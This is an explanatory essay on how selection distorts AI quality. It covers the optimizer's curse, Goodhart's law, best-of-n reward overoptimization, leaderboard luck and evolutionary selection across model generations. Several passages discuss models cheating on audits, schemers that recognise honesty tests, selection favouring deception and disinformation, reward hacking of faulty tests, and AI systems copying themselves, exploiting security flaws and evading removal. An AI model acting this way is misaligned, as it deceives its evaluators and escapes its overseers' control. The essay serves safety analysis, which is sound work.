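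More realistic tests avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic gave its automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments, instead of leaving it to invent them. In audits for cheating, this raised the tests' average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the audited models cheated about as often as before. Perhaps the models hadn't been holding back in the less realistic tests, or perhaps the improved tests were still too easy to recognise. We can't tell which from the cheating rate alone.

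## What goes wrong when the top scorer is picked from many candidates?

Developers often keep the candidate with the highest score instead of accepting any that pass. With a pass-or-fail test, a larger pool doesn't change what to expect of a randomly chosen candidate that passes. But pool size matters a lot when the top scorer is chosen, because each extra candidate is another chance of a high score, whether through quality or luck.

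### The best and the luckiest

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. If three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

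The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best option then usually gets the top score. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and if they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00, which were too low because of a simulation error.

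### What a high score is worth

Suppose the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score is the candidate's quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If a candidate scores 4, quality and error must add up to 4, and nothing distinguishes one from the other, so on average each contributes 2. The expected quality is therefore half the score. For normal distributions in general, with scores measured from the average,

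expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The scores here have a variance of 2, so the winner's score is on average √2 times the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a good approximation for that highest draw:

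(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 still raises the winner's expected quality by about 0.9, but the expected gap between its score and its quality grows by the same amount. A developer who instead accepted any candidate scoring above 2 would get an average quality of about 1.3 from either pool.

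### When extreme scores are mostly error

This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A score of 6 could come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or from an average quality of 0 and an error of 6. A quality of 3 is about 90 times rarer than a quality of 0. But if errors are normally distributed, an error of 6 is about 730,000 times rarer than an error of 3, so the first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second.

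If doubling the size of a large error instead makes it only 16 times rarer, the average candidate with the huge error becomes the likelier explanation, by more than five to one. At high scores, expected quality then falls as the score rises, from about 0.2 for a candidate that scores 20 to about 0.1 for one that scores 40. With normal errors, the same scores would imply expected qualities of 10 and 20.

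Distributions in which extreme values are this common have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has light ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered candidates that score above some bar and asked what happens to their average quality as the bar rises without limit. They proved that it falls back to the average of all candidates under these conditions:

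- Error is independent of quality.
- When two errors add up to something huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge. (This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.)
- Quality has a finite average and a much lighter tail than error. Extreme quality must be rarer than equally extreme error by a factor that grows faster than the score itself.

They also proved an opposite result. If quality has no upper limit, and error is independent of quality and has a tail like that of the normal distribution, the average quality above the bar rises without limit as the bar is raised.

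Both results depend on the errors being independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, but only candidates within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores, and the rest are scored exactly. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large upward errors, even though the errors have light tails.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers two further cases in which quality has an upper limit. If each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, the winner's quality rises as the pool grows, then levels off above the average. If the worst candidates have the most variable scores, picking the top scorer from a large enough pool is worse than picking at random, even when errors are normally distributed, because the top scorer then comes from the group whose scores vary most, however low its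 average.

Reinforcement learning can exploit heavy-tailed rewards while changing a model's behaviour less than selection would. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. But Kwa and colleagues proved that if reward has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while hardly changing, by very rarely giving a hugely overrated answer. By contrast, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the best of n answers raises the average reward no faster than a power of the logarithm of n.

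### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in it.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the score no longer tracks the goal, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.
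- **Causal:** someone changes the score without changing what it measures, as when a teacher alters grades.
- **Adversarial:** another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. In a possibly legendary case, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The optimizer's curse is regressional. Kwa and colleagues' first result is also regressional, because the error is noise unrelated to quality at any score. That result shows that regressional errors aren't always mild.

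*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional kind seems the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant think it can't be avoided. Both are right, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to work out that the winner with a score of 3.5 is probably worth 1.8, but not to find out which of the other 99 candidates was worth 2.5. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because ordinary candidates may give no sign of the change.

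### Picking the best of n answers

Researchers have mostly studied these effects on single answers, which are easy to produce in large numbers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then used each proxy to pick the top-scoring answer from many candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern, but it moved the model further from its original behaviour for the same gains and losses.

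Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of feedback in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion weights and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, then used them to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score at any n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when a third of the comparisons were wrong.

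They also proved a limit for a simplified version in which true quality is normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, of which a share p of the answers are relevant to the prompt, no method of selection can improve the average quality by more than

σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Drawing more candidates can't raise it, because the feedback doesn't contain enough information to identify better ones.

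To test whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B to score 16,000 answers from a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, but the model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Errors that were light-tailed and independent of quality wouldn't explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. Answers that a reward model badly overrates may tend to be bad ones.

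*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose right answers have higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Selection helps at first and later does harm. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

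n = exp(d<sup>2</sup> / 2s<sup>2</sup>)

where d is the difference between the two averages and s is the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If s is 0.5, it happens at about seven.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were no worse than average. The other six all involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, and picking their top scorer from 32 answers was 8 to 17 points less accurate than picking at random.

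These failures were rare in pools of 32, but larger pools could still have problems. A flaw that affects only the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 answers has almost no effect until the pool contains thousands of answers. It would also be hard to detect from general benchmark accuracy, because it leaves nearly all answers unaffected.

### From answers to whole models

A developer rarely has thousands of finished models to choose from, so luck affects the result less. But developers also make many smaller choices along the way, such as which training settings to keep, and the industry as a whole has many competitors.

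*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the resulting inflation in top scores on 14 public leaderboards at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified compared 173 systems on 500 programming tasks. The two leaders had each solved 79.2% of the tasks, and correcting for the inflation reduced this to 78.3%. That correction is small, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 systems from one another.

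*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a more direct test on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names, so that any advantage from keeping the better score would be due to luck. They also entered two variants, as a company might, and nine other models ranked between the two.

The theory for single answers applies best to errors caused by luck in the choice of test questions. A benchmark score averages many tasks, and a model can gain at most one point on each, so no single lucky task can raise the score much. These errors have light tails, and the top scorer is still a sensible choice.

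Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every task, such as one caused by training on the test questions or by a habit of cheating. The problem could be worst in a test for honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 model in 100 is a schemer that recognises the test and gets a perfect score, while honest models always make a few mistakes. A developer who picks the top scorer has about a 3% chance of picking a schemer from three models, and about a 95% chance from 300.

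### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, as in the normal example, where a score of 3.5 became an expected quality of 1.8. If all the scores are equally reliable and the errors are normal, shrinking corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which design is chosen.

Shrinking scores toward their average can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are more reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50. The labels on the other nine may be wrong by as much as 20, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine labels average about 49, and noise alone would explain most of their spread. Shrinking therefore brings the 60 down to just over 49, which makes the box labeled 50 the better choice. The nine boxes each held 45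 coins. The calculation requires knowing how noisy the labels are, and developers often don't know how noisy their tests are.

Testing the winner on new tasks measures how good it is without relying on the lucky score that made it the winner. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the top scorer's first score was an average of 2.4 percentage points too high. Their statistical correction reduced the error to 0.7 points without any new tasks. Halving the overestimate by adding tasks takes about four times as many tasks.

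A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more candidates and better measurements. In the normal example, testing 400 candidates once each gives a winner with an expected quality of 2.1. Testing 100 candidates four times each and averaging the results gives 2.2, if the errors are independent. Retesting only the finalists saves money, though luck will again contribute to the best new score. As with pass-or-fail tests, retesting doesn't help with errors that repeat, such as a reward model always overrating long answers.

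The third remedy is to limit the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used answers of known correctness to find the n at which selection began to do harm, then capped n there on other questions. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six coding cases and 0.85 points across all 65 cases. A rule that favours high scorers without always picking the top one did about as well.

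Limiting the number of candidates excludes good ones when errors have light tails. In the normal example, stopping at 100 candidates instead of 10,000 lowers quality by about 0.9. Accepting lower quality is easier to justify in the honesty test. If 90% of honest models score above some bar and the developer picks at random among all models that do, the chance of picking a schemer is about 1%, whether there are three models or 300.

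## What happens when selection repeats over generations of AI systems?

Many rounds of weak selection can have the same effect as picking the top scorer from a large pool, if each round starts with copies of whatever did well in the last one. AI developers do something like this when they build a new model from the architecture, data and outputs of a successful older one.

Suppose 10% of AI systems have some trait, such as flattering their users, and these systems have 10% more successors than the others. The odds of the trait start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. One generation provides only about 0.14 bits of selection and raises the trait's share from 10% to 10.9%, but the trait reaches half the population after about 23 generations and 90% after about 46. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 instead, the trait takes about 73 generations to reach half.

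Retesting the same models doesn't remove rivals that always pass, but repeated copying can, because their share shrinks whenever they have fewer successors than the flatterers. But if one rival in a hundred has as many successors as the flatterers for some other reason, those rivals spread just as fast, and flattery levels off at about 92%.

The length of a generation matters too. Seventy-three generations take a human lifetime if developers release one model a year, but about three days if an automated process produces a new version every hour.

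### Selection and copying

Successors are rarely exact copies. An equation published by the population geneticist George Price separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes in copying:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and relative fitness + average change in copying

A system's fitness is its number of successors, and its relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have more successors. The copying term is the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors, with each system weighted by how many successors it has.

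In the flattery example, the covariance is 0.9 percentage points, which is the whole change if copying is perfect. If developers train the flattery out of a tenth of the flatterers' successors, the copying term is −1.1 points, and the share of flatterers falls from 10% to 9.8% even though flattery still brings more successors.

If the trait is fitness and copying is perfect, the covariance equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. It applies poorly to AI, where developers change each new version on purpose and the copying term can be large.

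*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines family trees among two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. When developers train an existing model further, the new model usually supports fewer languages, and the drift is overwhelmingly towards English. The paper describes this as a sign of considerable market pressure. But the change happens between parent and child, so it belongs to the copying term. Developers seem to have changed the models to suit the market before less popular versions could die out.

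### A market of twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a market could change how AI agents behave without anyone retraining them. It gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

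Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other, wrong answers cost nothing but every token the agent wrote cost 1. Agents that went bankrupt left the market. Claude wrote each replacement's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without money, in which they removed two random agents each round and chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite. The table gives averages over ten runs.

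| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens made the agents briefer, as we would expect, but it also severely reduced their accuracy, which the market did not reward. Agents that wrote out more of their working got more answers right, but selection for short answers removed that working. For example, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

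The agents could not have been scheming to win, because the researchers never told them the payment rules or gave them any feedback. The change was also quick. The market that charged for tokens replaced about 49 agents per run, and the one that fined mistakes replaced only about 19, fewer than it started with. Selection could work this fast because every new prompt came from the top five agents.

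The effect of copying needs to be measured separately, because accuracy also rose in the version without selection. This may be because Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, although with only ten runs the rise could be chance. Selection may therefore explain only part of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, selection probably had to outweigh a drift in the opposite direction caused by copying.

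Customers who check the answers they get wouldn't keep paying for an agent that is right 10% of the time. As Pilgrim and colleagues note, the danger is greater in work that people can't or don't check. Most real AI services charge for tokens or limit them, so some pressure towards brevity already exists.

The same rules can also affect different models in opposite ways. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game where they gave to one another, and the more successful half advised the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control group without selection, so biased copying might explain some of the difference.

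Competition for human approval may favour deception more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The experiment did not test real audiences, and it changed models by training instead of eliminating unsuccessful ones. Still, it suggests that audiences can reward false claims, which would give dishonest systems an advantage in every generation.

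### When AI systems design their successors

In these experiments, people controlled both the rewards and how new agents arose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors while people still allocated the computing power.

Biologists usually treat mutations as small, random and roughly reversible. An AI system might instead design a successor that has little in common with it, and later systems are unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore places the possible programs on an endless tree, where each program has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its successors, based on set tasks or on their own judgement.

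What matters in the long run is a program's lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is

the limit of Z(s)<sup>1/s</sup> as s grows

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten it is ahead by 512 to 3. The exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because each descendant's line is part of the program's line.

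Harris uses the same idea to show when a trait's share of the population will approach 100%. This happens if programs with the trait grow faster in the long run than programs without it. Because growth rates may fluctuate forever, the theorem requires the lowest long-run rate with the trait to exceed the highest long-run rate without it. If we know only that the highest long-run rate is greater with the trait than without it, the trait's share will repeatedly come close to 100%, but it may also keep falling back.

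Average fitness need not rise over generations. In the simplest counterexample, each program can produce only one successor, which is always less fit than its parent. People can't give computing power to a better design that no program has produced. Biology has a milder version, called "survival of the flattest". A very fit organism can lose to a less fit one if most of its mutated offspring do badly, while those of the less fit organism do nearly as well as their parent. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

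Harris proves that fitness rises to its maximum if it has an upper limit and the programs satisfy a condition called η-locking. Under this condition, every program has at least some fixed probability η, which may be small, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. The population's average fitness then approaches the highest value that the tree can reach, and nearly every program ends up close to it. This happens because locking preserves each improvement. Locked copies of the fittest programs keep multiplying at their full rate and eventually outnumber the less fit programs.

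A weaker condition is that every program has a probability η of producing some successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run average growth rate is at least η times the maximum. With η at 10%, the guaranteed minimum is a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

### Deception that pays and disasters that are rare

Reaching maximum fitness is good only if fitness measures what people want. Harris considers a case in which a system's fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently. With η-locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions rise to their highest reachable values.

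Even a tiny benefit from deception would be enough for it to spread. If the most capable honest systems have a fitness of 10 and deception adds 0.1, the odds that a system is deceptive grow by 1% per generation and double about every 70 generations. Catching most forms of deception would not prevent this, because the population moves towards the most successful strategy it can reach, and a single form that still increases fitness could spread.

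Harris tentatively advises allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Systems might still cheat on the tasks, as agents already do when they exploit faulty tests, but they would no longer gain more successors by deceiving human evaluators.

The theory also covers systems whose value to people depends only partly on their fitness. If the average value at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected value approaches the average value at maximum fitness. This result fails if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do. For example, if each ordinary system does 1 unit of good and one in a million does 10 million units of harm, the average value is about −9, although almost every system is useful. If fitness has no upper limit, badly unfit programs can also keep reappearing in large numbers,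 even with locking.

Harris leaves out communication, coalitions and strategy among AI systems. Programs in the model can't adapt their designs to what people or other programs do, so the model can't represent a system that works out how people are selecting and plans around it. The tree also excludes merging code from different lines and reusing parts of earlier systems. Real developers do both, and distillation lets a trait pass from one company's models to another's. A forecast based on the separate growth rates of two lines could therefore be badly wrong.

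### Beliefs that look good on a test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates how deception might spread through repeated testing. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and an alignment signal (how good it looks on a test). A deceptive belief has a negative true value and a positive signal. Models that score well on the test are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

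In the simplest version, value and signal follow a joint normal distribution, with averages of zero and a correlation of ρ. The share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% if the test is unrelated to value, about 17% if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5, about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and 0% if the correlation is perfect. Selection removes beliefs that look bad, including harmless ones, so deceptive beliefs can become more common. With ρ at zero, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged about 35%.

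Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. The benign cluster had high value and a high signal, the neutral cluster was slightly positive on both, and the deceptive cluster had negative value but the same average signal as the benign one. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final beliefs.

The rise from 10% to 32% overstates the effect of selection because the two figures measure different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster it came from. Suppose, for illustration, that values and signals in each cluster are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that the other two clusters each contain 45% of beliefs. About 26% of beliefs would then count as deceptive before any selection. We can't use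 the formula above to calculate the true starting share, because it holds only for a single normal distribution.

Eicher also chose the average signals. The benign and deceptive clusters look equally good on average, so the test can't favour one over the other and mostly removes neutral beliefs. The simulation shows what happens if harmful beliefs are common and look as good as beneficial ones, but it doesn't show whether either condition holds in real models.

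The comparisons between kinds of testing depend less on a particular starting share. Improving the evaluators' ability to detect value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, lowered the models' true value. Combining both measures with mutation, which swaps in new beliefs, reduced deception by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell which combination produced most of the improvement.

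### Are AI systems wild or domesticated?

These models can show how fast an advantageous trait spreads, but not which traits are advantageous. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selfish traits will have an advantage, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without reproducing like animals, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. Hendrycks expects AI systems eventually to modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, fast enough for selection to move them away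 from what their original designers intended.

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps its own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. If one company's AI agents must never break the law and another's must only avoid getting caught, the second company's agents will tend to win, because they can do everything the first's can and more. Competition will also push companies to drop human checks that rarely find anything wrong. Careful developers may build altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

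Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. On their account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. We should therefore expect AI systems to have the traits people select for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees, and predicts that AI systems will be submissive and sycophantic and that the main danger will be that they confirm users' unhealthy beliefs.

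Boudry and Friederich add that competition has not made every risky technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become much safer, under strict regulation. They concede that AI has many more uses than either technology and that its inner workings are harder to understand, but they think neither difference would favour selfishness.

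They also describe exceptions:

- AI systems could "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision. Blind selection might then favour those best at surviving and taking resources.
- An army could breed systems for lethality. Such systems would be domesticated in the same way as fighting dogs, but not safe.
- A rogue actor could deliberately set up a contest for survival among AI systems.

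A selfish AI that understood its situation could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to pretend. That is a fair objection to the idea that natural selection would create the selfishness. But training might produce a few such pretenders, or schemers, for other reasons, and human selectors would then have to remove them. If schemers average as many successors as honest systems, their share stays the same, and if they average slightly more, it grows.

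In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model modify one of them, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction but disputes how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario, and points out that people chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests.

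The three also argued that farm animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how controllable the animal is, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program acts only on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet.

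Another objection is that many different people now modify and select AI systems. Even if a company selects for docility, a platform that uses its model may select for engagement. Boudry replies that countless farmers also bred crops without central control, and that any harm from an engaging AI would still come from human aims such as profit. His reply helps to show that the selection isn't blind, but it is less reassuring about the result. Pilgrim and colleagues had complete control over their market and still got agents that were usually wrong, because accuracy and token use were linked.

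Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that human-controlled breeding can fail because evaluators will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Users know even less about the systems they choose. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates people copying the AI choices of more successful peers, and assumes that they know which model their peers use and how satisfied those peers are, but not what strategy the model follows.

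Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting security flaws. Such copying is a step towards the ecosystem scenario, though it isn't yet evolution. Once systems spread like this, imperfect attempts to remove them would select for those that evade removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each attempt destroys 99% of ordinary copies but none of a resistant variant that starts as one copy in a million. Each attempt multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 100, so after three the variant makes up half of the remaining copies.

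Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the three scientists want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to achieve over models whose weights anyone can download, copy and modify. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.
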